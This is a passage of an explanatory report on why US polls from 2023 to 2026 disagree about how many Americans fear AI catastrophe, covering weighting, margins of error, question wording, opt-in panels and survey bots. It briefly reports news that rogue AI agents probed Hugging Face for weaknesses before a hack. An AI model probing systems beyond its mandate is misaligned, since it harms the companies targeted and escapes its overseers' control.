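# Why US polls disagree on how many Americans fear AI catastrophe

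## What do the polls report, and how is each percentage produced?

Since 2023, US pollsters have asked the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity or endanger its survival. People who build the technology raise the same worry. By September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, had joined Elon Musk in calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

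Two US polls from 2026 produced figures 46 percentage points apart on whether AI threatens humanity's survival. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of them thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Four months later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

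News organisations hire polling firms to run many of these polls. The London firm Public First interviewed Americans for Politico, and Ipsos did the same in 2023 for Reuters, which reported the results in *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*. Yahoo News used YouGov, which interviews people online; Android Central and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) both describe the results. YouGov also runs its own polls and has repeated one question about the end of the human race for years. It published an early result in April 2023, MarketingProfs reported the one for late 2024, and YouGov (2026) has the one for last spring. Advocacy groups commission polls too. Examples include Future of Life Institute (2025), from a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults*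 (2025).

The table lists ten of these polls, newest first. A concern question asks how worried a person is about an outcome, and a likelihood question asks how probable the person thinks it is, with the answer given in words or as a percentage.

| Pollster | Dates | Population and sample size | Recruitment | Outcome named | Type of question | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 Sept 2026 | Adults | Random digit dialling | AI could threaten human survival | Concern | 73% |
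| Public First for Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 Sept 2026 | 2,064 adults | Online | AI could destroy humanity | Likelihood (size of the risk) | 63% |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | – | Human extinction because of AI | Likelihood | 27% |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | Opt-in panel | AI will cause the end of the human race | Concern | 45% |
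| YouGov for Yahoo News, in SmarterArticles | 23–27 Oct 2025 | 1,770 adults | Opt-in panel | AI will destroy humanity | Likelihood | 53% |
| Future of Life Institute | Published Oct 2025 | Adults | – | Advanced AI without safeguards will significantly harm humanity | Likelihood | Half ("very likely") |
| Bullfinch Group for Demand Progress | 6–11 Sept 2025 | 2,000 adults | Online | Dangerous uses of AI in the next few years, such as weapons or blackmail | Yes or no | 63% |
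| YouGov, in MarketingProfs | 27 Nov–3 Dec 2024 | 1,110 adults | Opt-in panel | AI will cause the end of the human race | Concern | 36% |
| Ipsos for Reuters | Published May 2023 | Adults | – | AI could threaten civilization | Belief that it could happen | 61% |
| YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Opt-in panel | AI will cause the end of the human race | Concern | 46% |

### From the interview to the headline

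Each figure in the last column comes from the same steps: the pollster recruits people, asks them a question, weights the answers and adds some of them together, and then someone writes a headline.

Pollsters first choose which population to survey, and the polls differ in that choice. Quinnipiac aimed to represent all adults, YouGov in 2026 adult citizens, and The Argument registered voters. For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list or set of numbers covering nearly the whole population, so that each person has a known chance of selection. Quinnipiac has long done this through random digit dialling, which means calling randomly generated landline and mobile numbers. A pollster can also recruit people at random once and then interview them online repeatedly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania uses such a panel. Its *Artificial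 Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,320 adults who answered between 16 June and 19 July 2026, of whom 1,241 had also answered in the previous wave, in February and March. Annenberg did not ask about extinction, but it published enough of its calculations to be useful later in this report.

Opt-in panels are the cheaper and more common source of respondents for online polls. People sign up to take surveys, and the pollster picks a sample of them and weights it to resemble the population. YouGov describes its respondents this way. People who volunteer for surveys may differ from those who never would.

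In spring 2026 YouGov asked people how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". They could choose "very", "somewhat", "not very" or "not at all" concerned, or "not sure". This was the last of thirty questions that YouGov published from the survey, after items on deepfakes, job losses and conscious machines. YouGov also asked the same people another 55 questions that it did not publish. So respondents had already been thinking about AI for a while when they reached this question.

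No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters use weighting, which counts some respondents more than others until the sample has the right mix of ages, education levels, past votes and similar traits. In spring 2026, YouGov weighted by gender, age, race, education, region, voting history, party identification and voter registration. Its weights ranged from 0.051 to 5.017, so the respondent who counted most had nearly a hundred times the influence of the one who counted least. Some pollsters also weight by behaviour in the survey. The AI Policy Institute, a research and advocacy group, polls likely voters through web panels. Its *New Polling* (2026) describes also weighting them by whether they passed attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who are not reading.

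Weighting sounds like a place where a pollster could lose or gain a lot of points, but it can only move a result as far as the groups differ from one another. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, against 60% of Trump voters. Take a sample split evenly between the two and the combined figure is 65%. Get the split badly wrong, at 60 to 40, and it becomes 66%. Ideology divides people more: YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives as concerned in September 2026. There the same mistake would shift the total by 1.7 points. An error in political weighting therefore explains very little of a 46-point gap. (A trait that the pollster never measured is a different problem, since no weight can correct for it.)

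After weighting, the pollster has a percentage for each answer. The headline figure is usually a net, the sum of two or more of these percentages. Quinnipiac's 73% consists of 38% "very concerned" and 35% "somewhat concerned", and YouGov's 45% consists of 18% and 27%. Politico's 63% consists of 17% who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% who saw a "significant" risk and 26% who saw a "moderate" one. Whoever reports the poll chooses the cut-off, the point on the scale at which a respondent starts to count towards the headline figure.

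Nets are affected by two conventions, rounding and the treatment of people who answer "not sure". When YouGov asked in early 2026 about the danger that "a technology", with no mention of AI, would end the human race, it reported 14% very concerned, 26% somewhat concerned and 41% concerned in all. The first two figures add up to 40%, but the 41% is not an error. Pollsters commonly add the unrounded percentages and round once at the end, as Annenberg explains in its method note. The treatment of "not sure" answers matters more. Annenberg and YouGov both include them in the total on which they calculate percentages, and in YouGov's spring 2026 poll they came to 18%. If YouGov had counted only people with an opinion, the same interviews would have produced about 54% instead of 45%.

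The last step, writing the headline, often happens outside the polling firm and is the least precise. Politico's respondents rated the size of a risk, but Common Dreams reported their ratings as fear in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Landymore (2026) went further in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although two fifths of that majority had picked "moderate" and the article gives only 17% as almost certain. SmarterArticles similarly wrote in its title that most Americans fear the destruction of humanity, when 53% in the Yahoo News poll had rated its probability as "somewhat or very likely". Headlines can also make a figure smaller. The 25% in Jain's title leaves out voters who thought extinction likely and also ranked AI among their top two issues. Jain uses "don't care" to mean that voters didn't rank it there.

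### How much of the gap could be chance?

Polls usually come with a margin of error, the range within which a result would fall 95 times in 100 if it varied only through chance in sampling. The margin doesn't cover errors caused by question wording or by how respondents were recruited.

For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin on a percentage near 50 is 0.98/√*n*. The 0.98 is 1.96, the number of standard errors that takes in 95% of samples, multiplied by 0.5, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer that splits evenly. For Annenberg's 1,320 adults this comes to 2.7 points. But Annenberg weighted its sample, and a sample in which some people count for a great deal behaves like a smaller one. The design effect measures this loss of precision as the factor by which weighting increases the variance. Annenberg reports 1.67, so its 1,320 interviews carry about as much information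 as 790 unweighted ones would. The margin grows by the square root of the design effect:

0.98/√1320 × √1.67 ≈ 0.035, or about ±3.5 points.

Annenberg reports a margin of error of ±3.48 points for its full sample and just under ±5 points for each half (652 and 668 people). Halving a sample makes the margin about 1.4 times as wide, and a pollster needs four times as many people to halve the margin.

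Published margins of error are not fully comparable, because some pollsters appear to leave out the design effect. Public First interviewed 2,064 adults for Politico and reported ±2.2 points. YouGov also interviewed 2,064 adults for CBS in May 2026, and CBS News (2026) reported ±2.7. The formula without a design effect gives 2.2, so probably only the CBS margin accounts for weighting. Bullfinch's ±2.19 for 2,000 adults also matches the formula without a design effect. YouGov's ±3.8 for 1,099 citizens in spring 2026 matches the formula with a design effect of about 1.65, the value implied by the spread of its weights. For an opt-in panel, the calculation treats volunteers as if the pollster had drawn them at random, so the margin is at best an approximation.

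Sampling error is far too small to explain the gap between 27% and 73%. Suppose the polls by Quinnipiac and The Argument each had Annenberg's margin of ±3.5 points. Two independent polls can err in opposite directions, so the margin on the difference between them is larger by a factor of √2, or about ±4.9 points. Annenberg's comparison of its own two waves has a similar margin. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 2.4 points, with a 95% range from a fall of 7.2 to a rise of 2.4, or ±4.8. The 46-point gap is more than nine times as large as either margin. Even a 40-point gap would be within the normal range of chance only if each pollster had interviewed about 20 people, and The Argument interviewed 3,008.

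Chance can explain small differences. The one-point gap between YouGov's 46% in April 2023 and its 45% in spring 2026 is not, by itself, evidence that opinion changed.

A house effect is a consistent difference between one pollster's results and others' on the same subject, caused by the pollster's methods and not by public opinion. Larger samples would not remove it. One high figure from Quinnipiac and one low figure from The Argument do not establish a house effect for either, because the two also asked different questions of different populations, months apart. Finding a house effect requires comparing pollsters over several polls, with the questions and dates kept as similar as possible. Even then, someone still has to separate the effects of the pollster's different methods, such as how it recruits respondents and how it words its answer options.

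Chance doesn't explain the spread in the results. The other possible explanations are when the pollster ran the poll, how it recruited respondents, which outcome the question named, whether the question asked about concern or likelihood, which answer options and cut-off the pollster used, and what the survey asked earlier.

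## How much of the spread is a change of opinion over time?

The polls in the opening table span almost three and a half years. AI systems improved a great deal in that time and warnings about them grew louder, so Americans may have become more afraid. Comparing all the polls by date can't test this, because the questions changed too. YouGov has asked the same question repeatedly, so its polls can.

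### One question since 2023

The wording of YouGov's question about the end of the human race has hardly changed, though the 2026 version spells out "artificial intelligence (AI)" where the 2023 version had only "AI". YouGov asked the question twice in April 2023. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) adds a one-day poll from November 2023, YouGov (2025) gives results for March and June 2025, and MarketingProfs gives the result for late 2024.

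| Dates | Population and sample size | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Net | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% | YouGov |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% | YouGov |
| 20 Nov 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% | YouGov |
| 27 Nov–3 Dec 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | – | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% | YouGov |
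| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% | YouGov |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% | YouGov |
| September 2026 | – | – | – | 48–55% (estimate) | YouGov |

The last row is an estimate because YouGov's headline figures for September were split by ideology, with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned. If liberals, conservatives and everyone else each make up a third of the sample, and concern among everyone else falls between the other two groups, the national figure is between 50% and 55%. If only 40% of everyone else was concerned, it drops to 48%. Working forward from 2023 gives a similar result. Since then, concern has risen 19 points among liberals and fallen one point among conservatives. If it didn't change among everyone else, the national figure has risen six points, to 49% or 52% depending on which 2023 reading is used.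 About half of Americans is therefore a fair guess for September.

Concern clearly dipped and then recovered. It fell ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, and the margin of error on that difference is only about four points because the first survey was so large. A fresh sample in March 2025 gave 37%, so the low reading wasn't peculiar to one sample. The rise from 36% in late 2024 to 45% in spring 2026 is well outside its margin of about five points. The six-point rise between March and June 2025 barely exceeds its own margin, and the two-point rise from June 2025 to spring 2026 could easily be chance.

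Changes in YouGov's method are unlikely to explain the dip. YouGov alternated between polling adults and adult citizens, but non-citizens are fewer than one in ten adults. Even if they were 20 points more concerned than citizens, including them would raise the total by less than two points. The neighbouring questions changed more. The first poll of April 2023 had only three questions, and the one just before the question on AI catastrophe mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". The second poll that month rearranged the questions, and the result was again 46%. In spring 2026 the item came at the end of a long run of questions about AI. These changes could have moved any single reading by a few points, but it would take an odd coincidence for them to produce a fall and then a recovery.

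Between November 2023 and spring 2026, the share of adults who were concerned rose by only two points, but the share who were "not very" or "not at all" concerned fell by nine, from 47% to 38%. The share who were not sure rose from 11% to 18%. Among people with an opinion, concern went from about 48% to about 54%. Some of the extra uncertainty may come from the survey format, since people near the end of a long survey may pick "not sure" to finish sooner, but unconcerned people still seem to have become less common.

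Other questions give mixed support for the dip. In the same YouGov surveys, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in spring 2026. This is consistent with a dip, but the same respondents answered both questions, so an unusually optimistic sample would have lowered both figures. Gallup's data are more useful because they come from a different sample. Gallup (2026) reports that in its survey with Bentley University, attitudes towards AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. This roughly matches YouGov's pattern, but the downturn in attitudes came later.

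Pew Research Center (2026) found almost no change since 2023 in the share of Americans who say the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share was 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. It had jumped from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2023. YouGov began asking about the end of the human race in 2023, so it may have started too late to measure the largest shift in how Americans feel about AI.

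Pew's question is about daily life, and people can change their minds about extinction without changing their minds about that. YouGov's results on jobs suggest the same. The share of workers worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI was 35% in July 2023, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in spring 2026. Over the same years, the extinction figure fell by ten points and then rose most of the way back.

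The share of Americans concerned that AI could end the human race fell as AI tools spread through 2023 and 2024, even though people more familiar with AI were more concerned. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools "somewhat" or "very" often were concerned about the end of the human race, against 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, MarketingProfs reported 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, against 36% overall. If using AI made people worry, the national figure should have risen as more people used it. Early users were probably different from those who came later.

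### Liberals moved and conservatives did not

The total can stay flat even when opinion shifts a lot within one group, or in opposite directions in different groups. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

The split is hard to date exactly because the polls in between asked other questions. In August 2025 YouGov had people choose up to three of the likeliest causes of human extinction. Robots or AI got 16% overall, 18% among Republicans and 12% among Democrats, a difference that chance could produce in groups of 286 and 406 people. The three-choice limit also made Democrats less likely to pick AI, because 56% of them chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. When YouGov asked its question about "a technology"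 ending the human race, between 18 February and 1 March 2026, the figure was 46% among Democrats and 37% among Republicans. So some gap probably existed before the warnings of September 2026, and those warnings can't be its only cause.

The size of the current political gap depends on the question. In the Politico poll of mid-September, Harris voters were ten points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. YouGov's gap between liberals and conservatives was 17 points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious", a 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because ideology, party and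 past vote divide people slightly differently, but Harris voters, liberals and Democrats were the more worried group in each comparison.

President Trump may help explain why conservatives held steady at 44% or 45%. According to The Express Tribune, he has treated AI as an economic and technological priority and dismissed warnings that it threatens humanity's existence. Voters often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they trust. A simpler explanation could also fit: liberals came to distrust AI companies for other reasons, and their fear of extinction rose with the distrust. The polls don't show which explanation is right.

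### What was in the news in September 2026

The highest figures of 2026 came from polls taken or released during an unusual month. On 8 September the researcher David Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest and warned on X that the rapid development of self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. A day later even a local news site in northern California, Lost Coast Outpost, was polling its readers with *POLL! Are You Worried That A.I. Might Kill Us All?* (2026). By 15 September, fears of AI wiping out humanity had been surging for a week, according to NPR's *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026).

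AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, were also in the news. On 16 September, The Express Tribune reported that rogue OpenAI agents had looked for weaknesses at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two months before a major hack. The Quinnipiac University Poll's 30 September release opens by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents and the debate they started over safety and the race with China.

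These warnings reached people who don't follow AI. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) described a mother who stopped in the street when she came across insiders' predictions of human extinction while scrolling through social media. In the Politico poll, about half of adults thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

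There is less evidence than one might expect that the news drove the September figures up. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the share answering "more harm", 53%, had hardly changed since the pollster's March release. YouGov's series suggests a rise of between three and ten points from April to September, if the estimate above is right. But those two readings were five months apart, so some of the rise may have come before Coxon resigned.

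### Polls from the same month

Comparing polls from a single month removes most of the effect of time, so the remaining differences must come mainly from the pollsters' methods. September 2026 is a good month to compare because several pollsters asked about the dangers of AI then. The table includes CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, a milder outcome than the end of humanity.

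| Poll | Date | Fear or risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives; 48–55% overall (estimate) |
| Public First for Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Worried that AI will act on its own to harm people | "Most" |
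| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Quinnipiac's figure is ten points above Politico's and 18 to 25 points above the estimate for YouGov. The gap also appears without the estimate. Liberals were the more worried of the two groups in YouGov's headline, at 61%. That is lower than Quinnipiac's figure for all adults and about level with the 60% of Politico's Trump voters who saw at least a moderate risk. Switching from one pollster's question to another's therefore made about as much difference as switching from liberals to conservatives.

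The largest change between two actual readings in YouGov's series is a ten-point fall over about 20 months, from April 2023 to late 2024. If the September estimate counts as a reading, the rise since late 2024 is larger, at 12 to 19 points. The gap between YouGov and Quinnipiac within one month is larger than that rise across nearly the whole range of the estimate, and about equal to it only at the very top, with YouGov at 55%.

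Polls also disagreed before September 2026. In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of adults were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race, and a month later Ipsos reported that 61% thought AI could threaten civilization, so there was already a 15-point gap at the start of the period. In October 2025, YouGov's poll for Yahoo News found that 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. YouGov's regular question, which drew on the same panel, gave 43% four months earlier and 45% five months later. For a change of opinion to explain that difference, concern would have had to rise sharply and fall back in less than a year.

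The 27% in Jain, at the low end of the range, needs separate treatment because The Argument finished interviewing on 3 June, well before the September news. YouGov had found 45% two months earlier. Its series had moved by only two points in the nine months before that reading, so an 18-point drop in the spring is hard to believe. If concern was already rising towards September's level, The Argument should have found more concern than YouGov, since it polled later.

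These comparisons roughly divide the 46 points between The Argument's 27% and Quinnipiac's 73% into three parts. The Argument and YouGov differed by 18 points in the spring, and time can explain very little of that gap. YouGov's figure then rose by an estimated three to ten points from April to September, the part of the spread that may reflect a real change of opinion. The remaining 18 to 25 points are the difference between YouGov and Quinnipiac in September. By this count, time accounts for about 7% to 22% of the spread.

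The breakdown assumes that all three questions respond to events about equally, and they may not. The September warnings could move a voter from thinking extinction unlikely to thinking it likely, while someone who was already "somewhat concerned" stays in the same category on YouGov's scale. Even if the answers to the other questions moved twice as far as YouGov's did, time would explain at most 20 of the 46 points, leaving more than half of the gap to other causes.

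## Do different ways of recruiting respondents explain the gap?

A common explanation for alarming polls about AI is that the wrong people answer them. On this account, volunteers who take online surveys for money click on anything to reach the end, which makes the public look more frightened than it is. In a well-known precedent, recounted by Sides (2024) in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, a YouGov poll for The Economist in December 2023 found Holocaust denial among 20% of Americans under 30. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that Pew got 3% when it put the same question to a random sample a month later.

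For AI catastrophe, though, the pattern is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The highest figure, Quinnipiac's 73%, came from a random telephone sample, while several of the lower ones came from YouGov's opt-in panel.

### Four ways of finding respondents

YouGov uses a procedure called sample matching. For its April 2023 poll of 1,000 citizens, it drew a random sample from the American Community Survey, a very large government survey, balanced by gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration. YouGov didn't interview those people. Instead, it looked for a similar member of its own panel for each one, then weighted the result by much the same traits as in its 2026 poll. The matched sample looks like the country on every trait listed. It will also look like the country on fear of AI if panel volunteers feel about AI roughly as other people of the same age, education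 and politics do, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that.

The AI Policy Institute's web-panel polls are quicker and cover a narrower population. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its stated margin of error of 4.2 points implies a design effect of about 1.85, so its sample needed more correction by weighting than Annenberg's.

Quinnipiac uses random digit dialling, so nobody can volunteer. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology*, its interviewers call mostly between 5 and 9 in the evening, over four to seven days, and try an unanswered number at least three times. A typical national sample is a little over 1,300 adults. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) interviewed 1,316 in May 2026, with a margin of error of 3.4 points, including the design effect.

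Recruited probability panels, like the one Annenberg uses, also start from random selection. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, randomly selects households from a list covering about 97% of the household population and contacts them by post, email and telephone, and in person. Those who agree join its AmeriSpeak panel, which the Associated Press uses for the AP-NORC poll. Pew recruits its American Trends Panel by post from randomly selected addresses.

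Most people whom these organisations approach never take part. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) reports that, for a July 2026 survey, 24.9% of households joined the panel and 29.7% of the members selected for the survey completed it, for an overall rate of 7.4%. In a February 2026 Pew survey, 87% of the selected panel members responded, but Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) puts the cumulative rate at 3% after counting refusals and dropouts along the way. *The Accuracy of Measurements*, a comparison of probability and opt-in samples, notes that very low response rates in telephone polls have led some researchers to doubt that random sampling still has an advantage in practice, and adds its own evidence to that dispute. Random selection still prevents people from choosing themselves as respondents and from answering the same poll many times.

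### How wrong are opt-in panels?

Nobody knows the true share of Americans who fear AI catastrophe, so researchers test samples on facts that the government records. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) reports the most useful test of this kind. In the summer of 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 adults, about 5,000 from each of three probability panels and three opt-in sources. It weighted all six samples the same way and compared them with official figures on 28 subjects, such as benefits, work, health and voting. The results below come from that chapter and the study's summary, Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*.

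| Measure | Opt-in samples | Probability panels |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all adults | 5.8 points | 2.6 points |
| Best and worst sample | 5.0 and 6.4 points | 2.3 and 3.0 points |
| Average error, adults under 30 | 11.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Average error, Hispanic adults | 10.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Overestimate of turnout in 2020 | 3 points or less | 8 or 9 points |
| Answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 questions, all adults | 8% | 1–2% |
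| The same, adults under 30 | 15% | 1–2% |

The opt-in samples were clearly worse, and one reason was false answers. They overestimated the share of adults on food stamps by 16 points and on Social Security by 15. Many respondents said they had received at least three of four government benefits, which almost no one does. Pew calls people who make little or no effort to answer truthfully "bogus respondents". They answer carelessly, without reading or thinking, either at random or by favouring "yes" or the first option.

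Pollsters can give young people less weight if a sample has too many of them, but this doesn't correct any false answers they gave. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) notes that the standard statistical corrections for opt-in surveys assume that the answers are accurate.

Still, 5.8 points is an eighth of the 46-point gap between The Argument and Quinnipiac, and even the food stamps error is about a third of that gap. The test is also a limited guide to AI polls. It concerned facts rather than fears, the interviews are now five years old, and the figures can't be used to judge YouGov because Pew did not name the panels. All six samples did well on how people voted in 2020, the subject closest to political opinion.

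Sides points out that opt-in polls were more accurate than probability polls in the 2020 presidential election, and that YouGov does better than most opt-in firms. Rivers (2016), in *Pew Research*, makes the same case on YouGov's website, citing an earlier Pew comparison of nine opt-in samples with Pew's own panel. Both points are fair, but YouGov also ran the Holocaust poll. In that poll, 48% of adults under 30 opposed legal abortion in all or most circumstances, and Pew Research Center found 23% when it repeated the question. A pollster with a good record on elections can evidently still get bad data on young adults, though the record does suggest that the error in a whole-population figure is modest.

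### The arithmetic of careless answering

How far careless answers can push a result depends on three numbers. Let *b* be the share of respondents who answer carelessly, *p* the share of everyone else who are in the counted category (say, "very" or "somewhat" concerned), and *q* the share of careless answers that land there. Then

observed share = (1 − *b*)*p* + *bq*.

Suppose 35% of attentive respondents are concerned, 10% of all respondents answer carelessly, and half of the careless answers count as concerned. The pollster would report 0.9 × 35% + 0.1 × 50% = 36.5%, only 1.5 points above the figure for attentive respondents.

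Subtracting *p* from both sides gives the error, *b*(*q* − *p*). Careless answers therefore pull the result towards *q* but never past it. On YouGov's question, two of the five options count as concern, so someone clicking at random has a 40% chance of choosing one of them. YouGov reported 45% in spring 2026, so random clicking would have pulled that figure very slightly down.

People who always pick the first option distort the result more, because "very concerned" comes first and *q* is therefore 100%. If the careless share is Pew's 8%, the true figure behind YouGov's 45% would be about 40%.

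YouGov's data from April 2023 allow a rough check on that 8%. The poll asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, including alien invasion and a global inability to have children, and one person in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine. Some of them presumably do worry about everything, but if all of them were careless, the same correction as before would lower the poll's 46% for AI to 40%.

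Now try to produce Quinnipiac's result this way. Getting from a true 35% to 73% with *q* at 100% requires

*b* = (73 − 35) / (100 − 35) ≈ 58%.

If the starting point is The Argument's 27%, *b* has to be 63%. If careless people answer at random, no value of *b* is large enough, because two of Quinnipiac's four options count as concern and the result could not exceed 50%.

Quinnipiac University Poll also asked how much people trust the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% said "a lot", presumably the first option that interviewers read out, while 45% said "none at all". So at most 3% of the sample can have had a habit of always choosing the first option, and removing them would lower the 73% to 72%. Respondents also used the lower end of the concern scale, with 14% not so concerned and 11% not at all concerned.

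Correcting for careless answers widens the gap. In September 2026, Quinnipiac's figure was 18 to 25 points higher than the estimate for YouGov. If careless answers inflate reported fear in opt-in polls such as YouGov's by about five points, the corrected YouGov estimate is five points lower and the gap is about 23 to 30 points.

### AI systems that take surveys

The evidence so far mostly concerns human respondents. But anyone can also enrol software in an opt-in panel, and language models have made that software good at imitating a person. In May 2026 Pew Research Center calculated that someone with five bot accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece, could in principle make $30,000 a month. The scheme doesn't work on Pew's own panel, because each member has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month on average.

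Screening may not solve the problem. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, published in August 2026, tested trap questions, a commercial screening system and voter-file matching on 11,114 opt-in respondents and found no easy fix. The interviews date from November 2024, when AI agents were much less capable than they are now, and a language model is unlikely to fail a check meant to catch people who aren't reading. The same report says that panels which recruit offline at random are generally immune to the problem, "though they face other challenges" (Pew Research Center (2026)).

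The formula still applies to bots in a poll about AI catastrophe, but *q*, the share of bots that choose a concerned answer, is unknown, since a model told to act like an ordinary American will neither click at random nor say yes to everything. Suppose, pessimistically, that a fifth of YouGov's spring 2026 sample were bots. The figure for real people would then be 39% if 70% of the bots chose a concerned answer, and 51% if only 20% did. That error is serious for anyone who needs the exact number, but it is much smaller than the gap between polls. YouGov's result was also almost the same in April 2023, when far fewer people could have run such bots.

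### Similar questions, different samples

In 2026, pollsters with different kinds of samples asked nearly the same questions about AI within a few months of one another, which allows a more direct test than food stamps do. YouGov asked workers in the spring whether they worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI, and Annenberg had asked almost the same question in February and March. Quinnipiac's March telephone poll (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) and Pew's June survey both asked about the supply of jobs in general.

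| Question | Opt-in or web panel | Probability panel | Random telephone sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about losing job or hours to AI (workers only) | YouGov: 36% | Annenberg Public Policy Center: 41% | – |
| AI will have a negative effect on society or the country | YouGov: 46% | Annenberg Public Policy Center: 42% | – |
| More concerned than excited about AI | AI Policy Institute: 56% | Pew Research Center: 52% | – |
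| AI will mean fewer jobs | – | Pew Research Center: 71% | Quinnipiac University Poll: 70% |

(Annenberg reports 29% of all adults as worried about their own job, and another 30% as not working. Dividing 29 by the remaining 70 gives the 41% for workers.)

No pair differs by more than five points, which is about what sampling error alone would produce. The opt-in figure is higher in two comparisons and lower in one. The question about losing one's own job is the closest match in wording, and on that question the opt-in panel showed less worry than the probability panel. If volunteers were much more afraid of AI than everyone else, or if careless clicking were adding ten or twenty points to the results, the effect should appear somewhere in this table. Volunteers may have typical views about jobs and unusual views about extinction, but no one has offered a reason to expect this.

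Random samples also show the political divide that YouGov found. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll of late September 2026 thought AI was developing too quickly. That 22-point difference is close to the 24-point difference between the parties in YouGov's poll for The Economist the same month.

### Does a live interviewer raise the figure?

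Quinnipiac differs from YouGov in more than recruitment. Its respondents hear the questions from a person and answer aloud. They may find it a little more awkward to tell a stranger they are "not at all concerned" about human survival than to click that answer on a phone screen. They also can't look back over the list of options after hearing it.

The similar results on jobs, 70% by telephone and 71% on Pew's mostly online panel, suggest that interviewers don't raise worry about AI on every question. But in two other comparisons the telephone figure was higher, by 13 and 16 points. In September 2026, 77% of respondents to Quinnipiac's telephone poll wanted AI companies to stop or slow down development, while 64% of AP-NORC's respondents said AI was moving too fast. In March, 65% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll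 Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026), compared with 49% in Annenberg's survey that spring.

The wording differed in both cases, and the answer options account for the whole difference on data centres. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and 30% did. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed, slightly more than Quinnipiac's total. Similarly, only 2% of Quinnipiac's sample gave no answer about human survival, while 18% of YouGov's chose "not sure" in the spring. Part of the apparent effect of human interviewers is therefore probably due to not offering a neutral or "not sure" option.

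Interviewing people by telephone may still add a few points by itself. To measure that effect, a pollster would have to randomly assign people from one sample to a call or a web form and ask both groups the same question about AI catastrophe. AP-NORC and Pew both interview some panel members by telephone, but those members are few (53 of 1,165 in AP-NORC's July survey) and mostly differ from the online members in other ways, so comparing the two groups wouldn't show how much the telephone adds.

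### Adults and voters

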